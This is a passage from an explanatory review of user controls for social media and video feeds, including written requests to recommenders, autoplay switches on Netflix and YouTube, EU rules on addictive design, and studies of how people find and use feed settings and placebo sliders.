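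Participants could inspect what went into their feed, but they couldn't see what each part contributed. They could usually see how a post related to their instructions but struggled to tell which source it came from. One participant wanted to improve the list of searches but didn't know which ones to keep.

### Adding the request to the ranking score

Bonsai replaces the platform's recommender. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, instead add the request to an existing one:

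ranking score = usual score + w × match with the request

The usual score is the weighted sum of predicted actions, and w sets how much the request counts. Suppose a service has three posts for someone who asked for "more local news, less outrage", and a model rates each post from 0 to 1 on how well it matches the request.

| Post | Usual score | Match | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
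| Minister's insult causes uproar | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Neighbours at war over parking | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Council to reopen the swimming pool | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.30 |

With a weight of 0.5, the posts stay in their original order, and the user might conclude that the service ignored the request. With a weight of 1, the order reverses. The same written request can therefore reorder the feed or have no visible effect, depending on a weight the user may never see.

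A large language model would take far too long to read billions of items for every request. Carroll and colleagues therefore had one rate how well films matched invented requests, and used 220,000 of these ratings to train a smaller model. The smaller model converts each film into a list of numbers in advance. When a request arrives, the model converts it too, and a quick multiplication of the lists scores how well each film matches. The system can therefore use the request when gathering candidates, whereas the value sliders tested on X could only rearrange posts that X had already picked.

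The researchers first tested how far a request could move a simulated user's recommendations. They took two people from the MovieLens data and tried to make one person's list resemble the other's. The best combination of genre and decade filters closed much of the gap, and adding written requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of what remained. But a language model wrote the requests with access to the target list, and the researchers kept its best attempt. Few people have such a precise target or can describe it so well.

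They then recruited 19 users of the film site Letterboxd. Each person spent eight minutes with genre and decade filters, and eight minutes with the same filters plus a box for written requests, in varying order. The users rated both versions from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Able to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
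| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% | No |

The study shows that people liked having a text box in addition to two rather crude filters. The paper calls these filters "traditional controls", but neither version had sliders, so the study can't show that written requests are better than sliders.

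The novelty of a text box could explain the higher ratings more easily than the fall in films people had already seen. A placebo box that ignored what people typed would have helped to separate the effects. It is also unclear how much the usual recommender contributed. The researchers describe the combination as an interpolation, so the request's weight of 0.995 would leave 0.005 for predicted engagement. They combined positions in the two rankings, so at those weights a lead of 20,000 places in predicted engagement would offset only about 100 places in the match with the request. Participants were probably judging something close to a search engine for films, so the study provides less evidence about balancing a request against past behaviour.

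### Asking about what the user left out

Both methods depend on the sentence the user writes. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* tested whether an interview could improve it. A language model asks about the feed's purpose, then its subjects, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, the user rates how important that preference is. When one participant asked for news about "my community", the model asked which area that meant. The answer, northeast Ohio, went into the final description, and the participant preferred the resulting feed for its local focus.

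In the experiment, 400 US participants each began by describing a feed in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to the interview. The other half wrote a second description after reading advice on what to cover, including the feed's purpose and what to avoid. Everyone rated 20 posts from each of their two feeds, which appeared side by side in random order, and then chose between the feeds.

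| How people made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

(The published figures for written advice add up to 98%.)

The group given written advice is an important comparison because people might do better on a second attempt simply from having had longer to think. That doesn't seem to explain the result, since many people in this group changed their description so little that they couldn't tell the two feeds apart.

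The interview improved people's feeds modestly. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. The interview also seems to have made people fussier, since those interviewed rated even their first feed lower than the other group did.

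People who preferred their first feed often found the interview feed repetitive. Others got worse matches because they had asked for too much. One Star Wars fan saw more Star Wars posts before the interview than after it. The software chose from at most 20,000 posts, and each extra preference left fewer that matched. If 200 of them were local news, and a tenth of those were also calm, well sourced and from the right county, there would be just enough to fill the feed's 20 places. With one more condition, the software would have to add posts that didn't fit.

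The interview took longer than writing a description, and some participants complained about slow replies. But they reported no more mental effort than the group with written advice, and slightly less frustration. Many copied the model's suggested answers, which saved typing, but some of the preferences may have come from the model. The study lasted one session, so it doesn't show whether people would still want the same feed a week later.

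### Asking while people scroll

An interview can't anticipate every video, so *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) spreads the questions over everyday use of YouTube Shorts. In its browser extension, a user names a subject and chooses "See More" or "Avoid", and a language model writes a short list of what the subject includes. When a video is a borderline match, the extension asks the user whether it counts and updates the list. It also suggests new preferences, for example after someone watches several gaming videos and then dislikes one.

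The extension can't change YouTube's ranking formula, so it imitates a user. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match a "See More" preference, it searches for the subject in a background tab, then watches and likes some of the results. If YouTube is slow to respond, the extension inserts matching videos into the feed itself. It removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before they appear.

In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version, for up to five half-hour sessions each. The simpler version also let people type preferences and filtered out what they wanted to avoid. But it showed no questions in the feed, and it imitated a user only when someone created a "See More" preference or pressed a button.

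| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Times the software imitated a user | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Share of videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people who saw no questions in their feed refined a preference only once between them. One forgot the tool existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". The Compass group made 92 refinements, 73 of them in the feed, so the questions got people to adjust their preferences.

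It is less clear whether their answers improved the feed. The Compass group also got much more automatic upkeep, and its feeds already matched well before people had answered many questions. Barua and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the upkeep. A third group with automatic upkeep but no questions would have shown what the answers added.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well the software handled "Avoid" preferences, probably because both versions removed matching videos. So if someone typed "more local news, less outrage", Compass might mainly help with the local news. Its users felt significantly more in control. They also gave higher ratings for time well spent, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers recruited through personal connections and assigned people to the versions alternately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

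### Requests compared with sliders

None of these studies compared written requests with sliders, so the case for language rests mostly on what sliders can't express.

Even Alexandria's 78 value sliders left out things people wanted. A Bonsai user, by contrast, could ask for posts about video game development without getting posts about games in general. In the earlier comparison of rules with prompts, people also found prompts the easiest way to state a clear, general preference.

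*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* makes a related argument from interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. The researchers chose people who had engaged with low-quality news in a mock feed but gave it at most one of ten coins when describing their ideal feed. In the interviews, participants arranged 15 posts for a fictional reader. They often named the same values, such as balance and accuracy, but weighed them differently. The researchers conclude that a language model could capture these differences better than a fixed set of sliders.

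The participants did not suggest typing requests. One, quoted in the paper, wanted a sliding scale for "how varied they want their feed to be". One quotation is thin evidence that young people prefer sliders, but current request systems do handle variety badly. CTRL-Rec and the interview system both score one item at a time, so they can't follow an instruction to make half the feed local. A slider that sets quotas can do this easily, as Braids.social shows. A language model could also translate the instruction into a quota, but the recommender would need a step that applies the quota to the whole list.

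Writing a request also takes a kind of effort that moving a slider doesn't, because people have to describe something they may only recognise when they see it. One Bonsai user tried to describe their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that request when the people experiencing the conflict couldn't tune it out. The film study found no significant increase in effort, but it lasted minutes, while Bonsai users had to keep maintaining their feeds. One Bonsai user wanted more control while continuing to be "lazy" on social media.

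Users also have trouble checking whether the software is doing what they asked. Someone who asks for less outrage and sees fewer angry posts can't tell whether the request worked or the news was calmer that day. Users may not even recognise a mistake when they ask for qualities such as accuracy. Two of the young adults wanted to build a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. They would have had similar trouble judging whether a language model had followed a request for trustworthy news.

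*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two kinds of control. The service would keep a log of the user's requests, with up and down controls beside each one. The user could strengthen "more local news", weaken "less outrage" if it had removed too much, or edit an old request. In CTRL-Rec's formula, each request would have its own weight, which the user would adjust with the controls.

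The idea is untested. The log would help users adjust requests that are too strong or too weak and find ones they had forgotten, which might limit the "preference debt" that Pilot's designers worried about. It would not fix a request that the software had misunderstood. If the software counted every criticism of the council as outrage, pressing "up" would remove more local news. The user would also need to see which posts each request had moved or removed.

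## Autoplay switches

The controls covered so far change which items a feed contains or their order. An autoplay switch instead sets whether the next item starts without a decision from the user. If Mira does nothing when the match highlights end, she keeps watching with autoplay on and stops with it off.

### Next episodes, previews and endless scrolling

People use the word "autoplay" for several features, and a switch for one of them may leave the others running.

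| Feature | What happens by itself | What the user does to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Next-episode autoplay | Another episode or video starts when the current one ends | Nothing |
| Preview autoplay | A trailer or clip plays while the user is browsing | Picks something to watch |
| Endless scrolling | More items load whenever the user nears the end of the feed | Keeps scrolling |

Netflix turns on next-episode autoplay by default. As the credits approach, a "Next Episode" button appears, and the next episode starts after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. With autoplay off, the button still appears, but the next episode starts only if the viewer clicks it. Schaffner and colleagues (2024) note in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* that people can change this setting only in a web browser, although the change also applies to their televisions and phones.

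TikTok combines automatic playing with endless scrolling. Each video starts by itself, but the user has to swipe to reach the next one. Schaffner and colleagues suggest that this swipe could count as a form of consent. A switch like Netflix's would therefore make little difference on TikTok. To create a stopping point, TikTok would have to do something else, such as pause the feed after a certain number of videos.

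Trailers, clips and other promotional videos made up less than 2% of the time participants in the Netflix study spent watching, but 46% of the videos in their viewing records. In 60% of cases, participants who started a new title had already seen a promotion for it. This doesn't show that the promotions persuaded them, because some previews play when a viewer hovers over a title, so people may see more previews of titles that already interest them.

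### What happened when Netflix users switched autoplay off

Schaffner and colleagues ran their experiment on next-episode autoplay between June and August 2023. Participants had to be US adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. Of the 1,203 people who completed a screening survey, 262 qualified. The researchers invited 92 of them, and 78 finished. They excluded two who had misreported the age of their accounts, which left 76.

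The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to switch autoplay off and the other half to leave it on, and asked everyone to watch as usual. The study lasted between 10 and 17 days, and a browser extension checked that people kept to their assigned setting. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and sent them to the researchers. The records covered the study and the six months before it, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memories of how much they had watched.

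The table shows the averages before the study and the effect of switching autoplay off, which is the change in the group that switched it off minus the change in the group that kept it on. A session is a series of viewings less than ten minutes apart.

| Measure | Average before the study | Effect of switching autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | −21.0 minutes |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | −17.6 minutes |
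| Gap between viewings in a session | About 1 minute | +24.4 seconds |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No detectable change |

Sessions were probably shorter because people used the longer gaps to decide whether to continue, and sometimes stopped. The gaps can't account for the difference directly, since even five of them would add only two minutes.

Daily viewing rose in both groups, but by 21 minutes less in the group that switched autoplay off. The people who kept autoplay must have increased their viewing by more than 21 minutes a day, which is over 40% if they started near the average. Schaffner and colleagues think that taking part in a study about Netflix made everyone watch more. If so, the experiment may mainly show that autoplay makes people watch even more when their viewing is already rising, and someone who switches it off in an ordinary week may save less than 21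 minutes a day.

Sessions stayed about as long as before in the group with autoplay and became shorter in the group without it. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers compared the 11-day study period with 164 earlier periods of the same length, taken from six months of data. If they had picked one earlier period at random for each group, they would have seen a difference this large only about 1.3% of the time (p = 0.013). But the earlier periods overlap heavily. Six months contains only about 16 separate 11-day periods, so the researchers had less information about normal variation than 164 separate periods would have given them.

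With 38 people in each group, a few heavy viewers could also shift the averages a lot. Five people in the autoplay group each watching an extra 2 hours and 40 minutes a day would produce the whole 21-minute difference. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size could be quite different in a larger study.

Some of the time saved may not have been viewing, because Netflix's records show what was playing even if the viewer had fallen asleep or left the room. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep or as background noise. One who switched autoplay off said that if they were up cleaning when an episode ended, they often didn't start another. For people like this, switching autoplay off may mostly reduce the time Netflix plays with nobody watching.

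### What the viewers thought of it

Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Only about one in six kept track of how many episodes they had watched. All of them had autoplay on, but 62% disagreed when asked whether they liked content to play automatically.

Afterwards, about half of the people who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to leave it off, and 13% were undecided. Those who wanted it back mostly mentioned convenience, such as not having to get out of a "comfortable bed" to find the remote. Others did so out of habit, including one who wrote, "I like putting things back like they were". If autoplay had been off when these people first joined Netflix, they might have been just as content to leave it off.

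Participants who planned to leave autoplay off liked having a moment to decide. One started counting episodes, because pressing the button three times made it obvious that this was the third episode. A viewer can get this benefit without wanting to watch less.

Because participants followed instructions, the experiment can't measure how many people would turn autoplay off on their own. It also excluded anyone who had already done so, probably including some of the people who most wanted it off. The effect on people who choose to turn it off could be larger if they struggle to stop watching, or smaller if they already manage their viewing well. The viewing records also don't show whether people slept better or did anything more worthwhile with the time.

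In *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay*, Schaffner says five seconds is "hardly enough time" for viewers to reconsider why they opened Netflix. The researchers suggest letting people choose a longer countdown or set how many episodes can play before autoplay stops, though the experiment tested neither option. With a limit of two, someone could watch two episodes without reaching for the remote, but would have to decide about the third.

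### Autoplay among YouTube's other features

Autoplay is only one of the features that can make people feel they have lost control of their time. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) asked 120 US users of YouTube's mobile app to name three things that made them feel most in control of their time in the app and three that made them feel least in control. A sense of agency is the feeling of initiating one's own actions. The participants were fairly heavy users, with a median of 101 minutes a day on YouTube across all their devices.

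Of the 720 answers, 467 named a specific feature of the app. The table shows the nine features that came up at least 15 times.

| Feature | Mentions | Share saying it made them feel less in control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Watch history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
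| Play controls, such as pause | 24 | 12% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

People complained about autoplay roughly 28 times and recommendations roughly 99 times. These counts reflect what came to mind and don't measure how much each feature affects viewing, but they suggest that turning autoplay off would leave YouTube users with most of what they complained about. Even when recommendations matched people's interests, some found them useful and others found them too hard to resist.

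All 39 people who mentioned YouTube playlists said that playlists made them feel more in control, even though a playlist, like autoplay, starts the next video without asking. With a playlist, the user has chosen the videos in advance, and the list ends. One person objected to autoplay because the app would "start acting before I've told it to do anything". Whether the user has agreed to the next video may therefore matter more than whether it starts by itself. A service could offer a setting that lets playlists continue but stops when the next video is only a recommendation.

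YouTube already had an autoplay switch at the time, so the people who complained could have turned autoplay off. Some may not have known about the switch, and some were annoyed that autoplay had come back on "automatically".

Lukoff and colleagues then held design sessions with 13 YouTube users in Seattle, who sketched changes to the app and compared mock-ups. How much control people wanted depended on why they had opened YouTube, so a single permanent setting does not suit every visit. Someone looking for a recipe wanted to search, watch the video and leave. Someone who wanted to relax was often happy to let YouTube choose, and one participant pointed out that searching could take more time.

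### Switching between two versions of YouTube

In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) built an Android app to test a more flexible control. The app played YouTube videos and had two versions, "Explore" and "Focus".

| Part of the app | Explore | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage | Unlimited recommendations | No recommendations unless the user turns on a category |
| Search | Adds the word "viral" to every search | Gives YouTube's normal results |
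| Below the video | Related videos | Nothing |
| When the video ends | A related video starts | Nothing starts |

The researchers surveyed 606 US YouTube users and recruited participants from the 48% who were trying to take more control of their time on YouTube or planned to start within a month. Only 37% of the goals people listed were about spending less time on YouTube, while 51% were about the kind of videos they watched, such as more educational ones.

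The 46 people who completed the experiment used Explore for a week and Focus for a week, in varying order. In the third week they had a "Switch" version with a button to move between the two. They had to use the app on at least three days each week, for at least 30 minutes in total. After a session, the app could ask them to rate it from 1 to 7 for how much they had felt in control, how satisfied they were, and how well it had supported their personal goals.

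| Median | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Minutes per video | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Feeling of control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People rated both Focus and Switch significantly higher than Explore on all three questions. They rated Switch significantly higher than Focus only on satisfaction. The paper prints a p-value of 0.14 for the difference in control ratings between Focus and Explore, but the test result it reports implies about 0.014.

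These results do not isolate the effect of autoplay, because Focus also removed most recommendations and fixed the search. Explore was designed to be distracting, and one participant said its search "was not working very well at all". People might have preferred Focus even if it had kept autoplay. To separate the effects, the researchers could have tested four versions, with recommendations and autoplay each on or off, all with the same search. One participant did call autoplay "a big reason for continual watching".

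Participants spent more time in Focus than in Explore, although nothing in Focus started by itself. The Netflix study measured something different, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. People in Focus started fewer videos and stayed with each one longer. They may also have used Focus for things they would normally have done on YouTube, while Explore was a poor substitute because its recommendations were not personalised. Participants used SwitchTube for about two hours a week. Before the experiment, their median estimate of the time they spent in YouTube's own app was 87 minutes a day, or about ten hours a week. Lukoff and colleagues did not measure how much participants used YouTube itself during the study, so their total viewing could have gone up or down.

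In the third week, the median participant switched between the two modes 8.5 times, and the middle half switched 4 to 13 times. Some of this switching was curiosity about the button. But people also chose Focus for practical searches, such as how to fix a flat tyre, and Explore for entertainment. Others searched in Focus, then switched to Explore once a video was playing to see related ones. This let them avoid the homepage recommendations and still browse a subject they had chosen.

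The ratings suggest that such an easy switch can be useful, at least for a week. The researchers had wondered beforehand whether it would be useless, since people could leave Focus as soon as they felt tempted. However, Switch's ratings may have been higher because it always came last, when people had already learned both modes and become used to the app. The button was also on the homepage, whereas a Netflix viewer on the sofa has to open a browser to change the autoplay setting. That makes Netflix's switch inconvenient for someone who wants autoplay only on some evenings, though it could help someone who wants to leave autoplay off.

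### New rules for adults and minors

European regulators have begun to treat autoplay as a design choice that companies must answer for, as well as a personal setting. In July 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings accusing Facebook and Instagram of addictive design under the DSA. It wanted Meta to disable autoplay and endless scrolling or face a fine of up to $12 billion, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). The findings are not final, and Meta can contest them.

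On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. According to press reports on the draft, summarised in 张's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026), companies would have to let adults switch off autoplay, rewards for daily use, and notifications unrelated to their own activity. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

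A right to switch autoplay off would change little on Netflix and YouTube, which already have a switch, unless it also made the switch easier to find. It would matter more on services without one. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. The Netflix survey gives this objection some support, since most participants disliked autoplay but had left it on. But turning autoplay off by default would not suit everyone either, because about half of those who tried going without it wanted it back.

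For minors, lawmakers are relying more on defaults and bans. California's coming ban on personalised feeds for under-16s also covers autoplay. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would set binding rules for the design of services that minors use, including default settings, notifications and reward features (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). The EU's existing guidelines on protecting minors are not legally binding. The Act needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

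The experiments described here included only adults, so they can't show how much turning autoplay off by default would reduce children's viewing. Schaffner and colleagues cite earlier research in which autoplay made it harder for children to regulate their own viewing, and parents had to step in more often. That is a reason to expect a benefit from turning it off, but children may respond differently from adults to the extra click and simply press the button for the next cartoon.

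## Whether people find the controls and feel in control

Netflix viewers won't find the autoplay switch on their television, and other controls are just as easy to miss. To use a control, people have to suspect that it exists, look in the right place and recognise it.

### Looking for settings on Facebook

Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, studied these steps on Facebook's desktop site. They defined a feed broadly, so the settings they studied covered notifications, private messages and advertisements as well as the main News Feed.

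In August 2019 they asked 75 people online whether each of 35 settings existed. Facebook really had 24 of them, and the other 11 did not exist. The average participant gave 23 correct answers, but someone who said that every setting existed would have got 24 right. The researchers therefore also scored how well each person could tell the real settings from the others, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

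MCC = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

- a is the number of real settings the person recognised.
- b is the number of non-existent settings the person believed in.
- c is the number of real settings the person thought did not exist.
- d is the number of non-existent settings the person rejected.

Perfect answers have a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, while guessing or saying yes to everything scores about 0. Someone who recognised 16 real settings and rejected 7 non-existent ones would have 23 of 35 answers correct and an MCC of (16 × 7 − 4 × 8) / √(20 × 24 × 11 × 15), or 0.28. The actual average was 0.285.

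About half the participants (38 of 75) did no better than chance, although 35 questions are too few to tell slight knowledge from luck. Most people did not think Facebook had settings for personalising ads, but they did think it had settings for notifications and for adjusting the feed, including several that it lacked. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident in their answers but no more accurate.

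Earlier that summer, before the survey, the researchers had watched 36 other people look for six settings on their own accounts, usually with one to three minutes for each. Only one task, prioritizing a friend's posts, concerned the order of the News Feed. The others included silencing message sounds, stopping ads based on profile information and deleting the account. The paper doesn't give a success rate for each task, but everyone had trouble finding at least one setting. People often made a reasonable guess about where a setting would be but opened the wrong page. For example, many opened "Events" to turn off birthday notifications.

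Some people wrongly believed they had completed a task. Ten people who were asked to delete their account chose to deactivate it instead, which is temporary, and eight of them thought this would delete it permanently. Nine picked the wrong setting for ads. Facebook's usage logs would presumably record these mistakes as use of the controls.

Facebook redesigned its notification settings during the study. The 13 people who saw the old page took an average of 34 seconds to turn off message sounds, while the 23 who saw the new one took 73 seconds. Facebook had moved the setting under the heading "Browser", and most people with the new page looked for a heading about sounds or messages, which did not exist. The two groups were small and the researchers did not assign people to them, but the move is a convincing explanation for the difference because the time needed for birthday notifications,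 which kept their own heading, did not change significantly.

After these tasks, the researchers took 35 of the 36 people on a tour of the settings and asked whether they wanted to change each one. All but two (94%) changed something. This shows that people had unmet wishes, but the percentage exaggerates how strong those wishes were, because one change on a long tour was enough to count. Someone with only a 5% chance of changing each of 60 settings would still have a 95% chance of changing at least one.

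Many of the changes concerned advertising. Around 80% of people changed an ad preference, and 20 of the 35 removed an interest that Facebook had inferred, mostly because it was wrong. Eight wrongly thought that turning off personalisation, or removing interests or advertisers, would reduce the number of ads. People usually left a setting alone because they had no preference.

The tour also showed how poorly people remember their own settings. One participant said they refused to unfollow anyone, then found several people on their unfollow list. In all, 86% had unfollowed someone, though some had forgotten doing so.

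### Newer figures on awareness and use

Many people may never look for a feed control because they don't notice that an algorithm chooses what they see. In a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in five EU countries, 42% said they didn't notice this, according to the Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms*.

*Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective* (2024), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 26% of users had tried content controls, the settings that let people choose what they see. The technology news site DIGIT adds that 47% knew about them but had never used them, and 22% had not heard of them. So about a third of those who knew about the controls had used them. Awareness is probably lower for individual controls, since 44% of US YouTube users did not know about "Not interested".

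Ofcom based these figures on an October 2023 survey of 2,149 people aged 16 and over, described in its *Terms and conditions and content controls* (2024). Of those who had used the controls, 38% said their experience had improved and 44% said it hadn't changed. These answers are limited because they rely on memory and combine many different controls.

Teenagers still struggle with settings pages. In *Available but Not Usable*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people aged 14 to 17 to complete tasks such as setting a screen-time limit or making an account private on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat or YouTube. Most attempts took more effort than an expert's direct route. This is only weak evidence of bad design, because anyone who doesn't know the shortest route is likely to take a longer one. None of the tasks changed a feed's ranking.

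A service can raise awareness of a setting by asking people about it directly. In an experiment on a mock social media platform, only 4% of participants who got no prompt checked their content settings, compared with 17% to 23% of those who got one (Ofcom, *Behavioural insights to empower social media users*, 2024). Prompts that stressed how easy the settings were to change worked better than those that appealed to a sense of control.

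In another experiment on a mock platform, 3,500 UK adults had to choose at sign-up between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues (2025), in *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice?*, varied how the choice looked. When neither option was pre-selected, 24% chose the reduced feed. This fell to 15% when "All content types" was pre-selected, and rose to 29% when the page showed examples of sensitive content. People rarely looked for examples when the page didn't show them, and only five of the roughly 700 people who saw the basic design clicked "Learn more".

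Participants then scrolled through 24 posts, 12 of which contained hate, violence or misinformation in the full feed, compared with two in the reduced feed. Afterwards, 88% kept their original setting. The group with a pre-selected option changed settings no more often than the group without one. The researchers had expected more changes in that group because the pre-selected option had apparently steered about one person in ten away from the reduced feed.

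People may have been reluctant to change a setting once they had it, or they may not have cared much about it. The switching patterns give some support to the second explanation. Based on the published numbers, about 12% of those with the full feed switched to the reduced one, and about 13% switched the other way. The most common reason for leaving the full feed was upsetting content, but 65% of those who left the reduced feed were curious about what would change. *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds*, by the Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the trial with Ofcom, suggests that people may prefer to skip posts or block accounts as they go. A single session with invented posts is a poor test of this, since people had little reason to care about a feed they would never see again.

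### A slider that shuffles the feed

Even people who find and use a control may not be able to tell whether it works. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues had people use a Twitter feed with a slider for the popularity of the posts. A placebo version of the slider put the posts in random order. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had a control, whether or not the control worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

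The researchers also found that using the existing controls on real feeds had little effect on people's satisfaction, and that people often relied on workarounds such as scrolling quickly.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, studied why people would like a slider that does nothing. In spring 2023, they recruited participants from a panel of US households randomly selected from a national address list. After exclusions, 762 people remained in five randomly assigned groups.

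| What people saw | Number of people | Share who used the control |
|---|---|---|
| No control, newest posts first | 66 | |
| No control, random order | 66 | |
| Working popularity slider | 254 | 32% |
| Placebo slider | 226 | 28% |
| Button that swapped the first two threads | 150 | 29% |

Each person spent 60 seconds browsing posts about subjects they had picked, such as sport or technology. The working slider had seven positions, each showing threads in a different range of popularity. The placebo slider shuffled all the threads, divided them into seven groups and showed one group at each position. Until someone touched the slider, both versions showed the newest posts first, like the first group's feed.

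The researchers compared four possible explanations for a placebo effect, each with its own prediction:

- **Expectation:** People expect the slider to improve the feed, so they notice signs that it has. People who use either slider should feel more in control and therefore be more satisfied.
- **Clicking:** People have learned to associate clicking with getting what they want. Anyone who clicks should be more satisfied, even with the swap button, but shouldn't feel more in control.
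- **Having the option:** People like being able to take control. Those who see a slider should feel more in control and be more satisfied even if they never touch it.
- **Randomness:** A shuffled feed may be more varied or surprising. People should like it more than a chronological feed even without a slider.

The five groups were about equally satisfied. The largest difference, between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider, was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers estimated a 96% probability that it was below 0.45. In the 2018 study, the placebo slider had raised satisfaction by about one point compared with no slider.

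To test the explanations, they estimated how each part of the experience changed the odds of a high rating (the chance of a high rating divided by the chance of a lower one). The last column gives the estimated probability that the odds rose by more than 10%.

| Explanation | What the researchers compared | Odds of a high rating multiplied by | Probability of a rise above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Feeling of control after using the placebo slider | 1.5 | 92% |
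| Expectation | Feeling of control after using the working slider | 1.3 | 85% |
| Clicking | Satisfaction after using the swap button | 1.0 | 25% |
| Having the option | Feeling of control with an unused slider | 0.91 | 9% |
| Randomness | Satisfaction with a shuffled feed | 0.96 | 11% |

With the placebo slider, the odds of feeling in control were 1.5 times as high, and the estimated chance rose from 8% to 12%. People who felt more in control were also more satisfied.

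Only people who used a slider seem to have benefited, and it made little difference whether the slider was real. Expectation best explains this pattern. If people liked having the option, the two-thirds or more who ignored the slider would have benefited too, and the average for the whole group would have risen further. If they liked clicking, the swap button would also have pleased them, and if they liked variety, the shuffled feed would have pleased people who had no slider.

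The low usage also helps explain the small overall effect. If the whole 0.13 points came from the 32% who used the working slider, they gained about 0.4 points on average. That is still less than half the effect in the earlier study.

However, the evidence for expectation is indirect. The researchers did not measure what people expected, because asking about expectations can change them. People also decided for themselves whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis didn't adjust for. Enjoying the feed may also have made people more likely to say they had controlled it, rather than the other way around. The researchers removed 459 people for low-quality answers, over a third of those who had seen the final version of the experiment, so the sample is less representative than its recruitment suggests.

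The 762 participants had not used their own Twitter accounts, and a slider may matter more on a feed people care about. The follow-up analysis covered 123 people who used their own feeds. Most were recruited in July 2023 through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Some tried the feed with no slider, a working slider and a placebo slider in turn. Others got a slider labelled "Popularity" with no explanation, as in 2018.

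More people used the sliders this time (60% to 67%), but people with the standard working slider were no more satisfied on average than those without one. Again, those who used a slider seemed slightly more satisfied. People also felt more in control when a slider was merely present, which fits the idea that they value having the option, but those who left it alone weren't more satisfied. Some people may have taken "I felt in control" to mean "I could have changed this", and others "I did change this". The follow-up also had too few participants to rule out the clicking explanation.

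The researchers suggest that the effect was so much larger in 2018 because the earlier placebo may have been useful. Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider let people see more posts. In the new experiment, people could get more posts by scrolling.

Research outside social media also suggests that expectation contributes to people's sense of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, in which people chose between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good result. When it did, it was because some already believed the options differed.

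### Offering a filter for toxic politics

Expectations can also make a feed seem worse. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026), respondents rated posts from a fictional platform, and half could first choose to filter out toxic political content. Everyone saw the same posts, so the filter was effectively a placebo.

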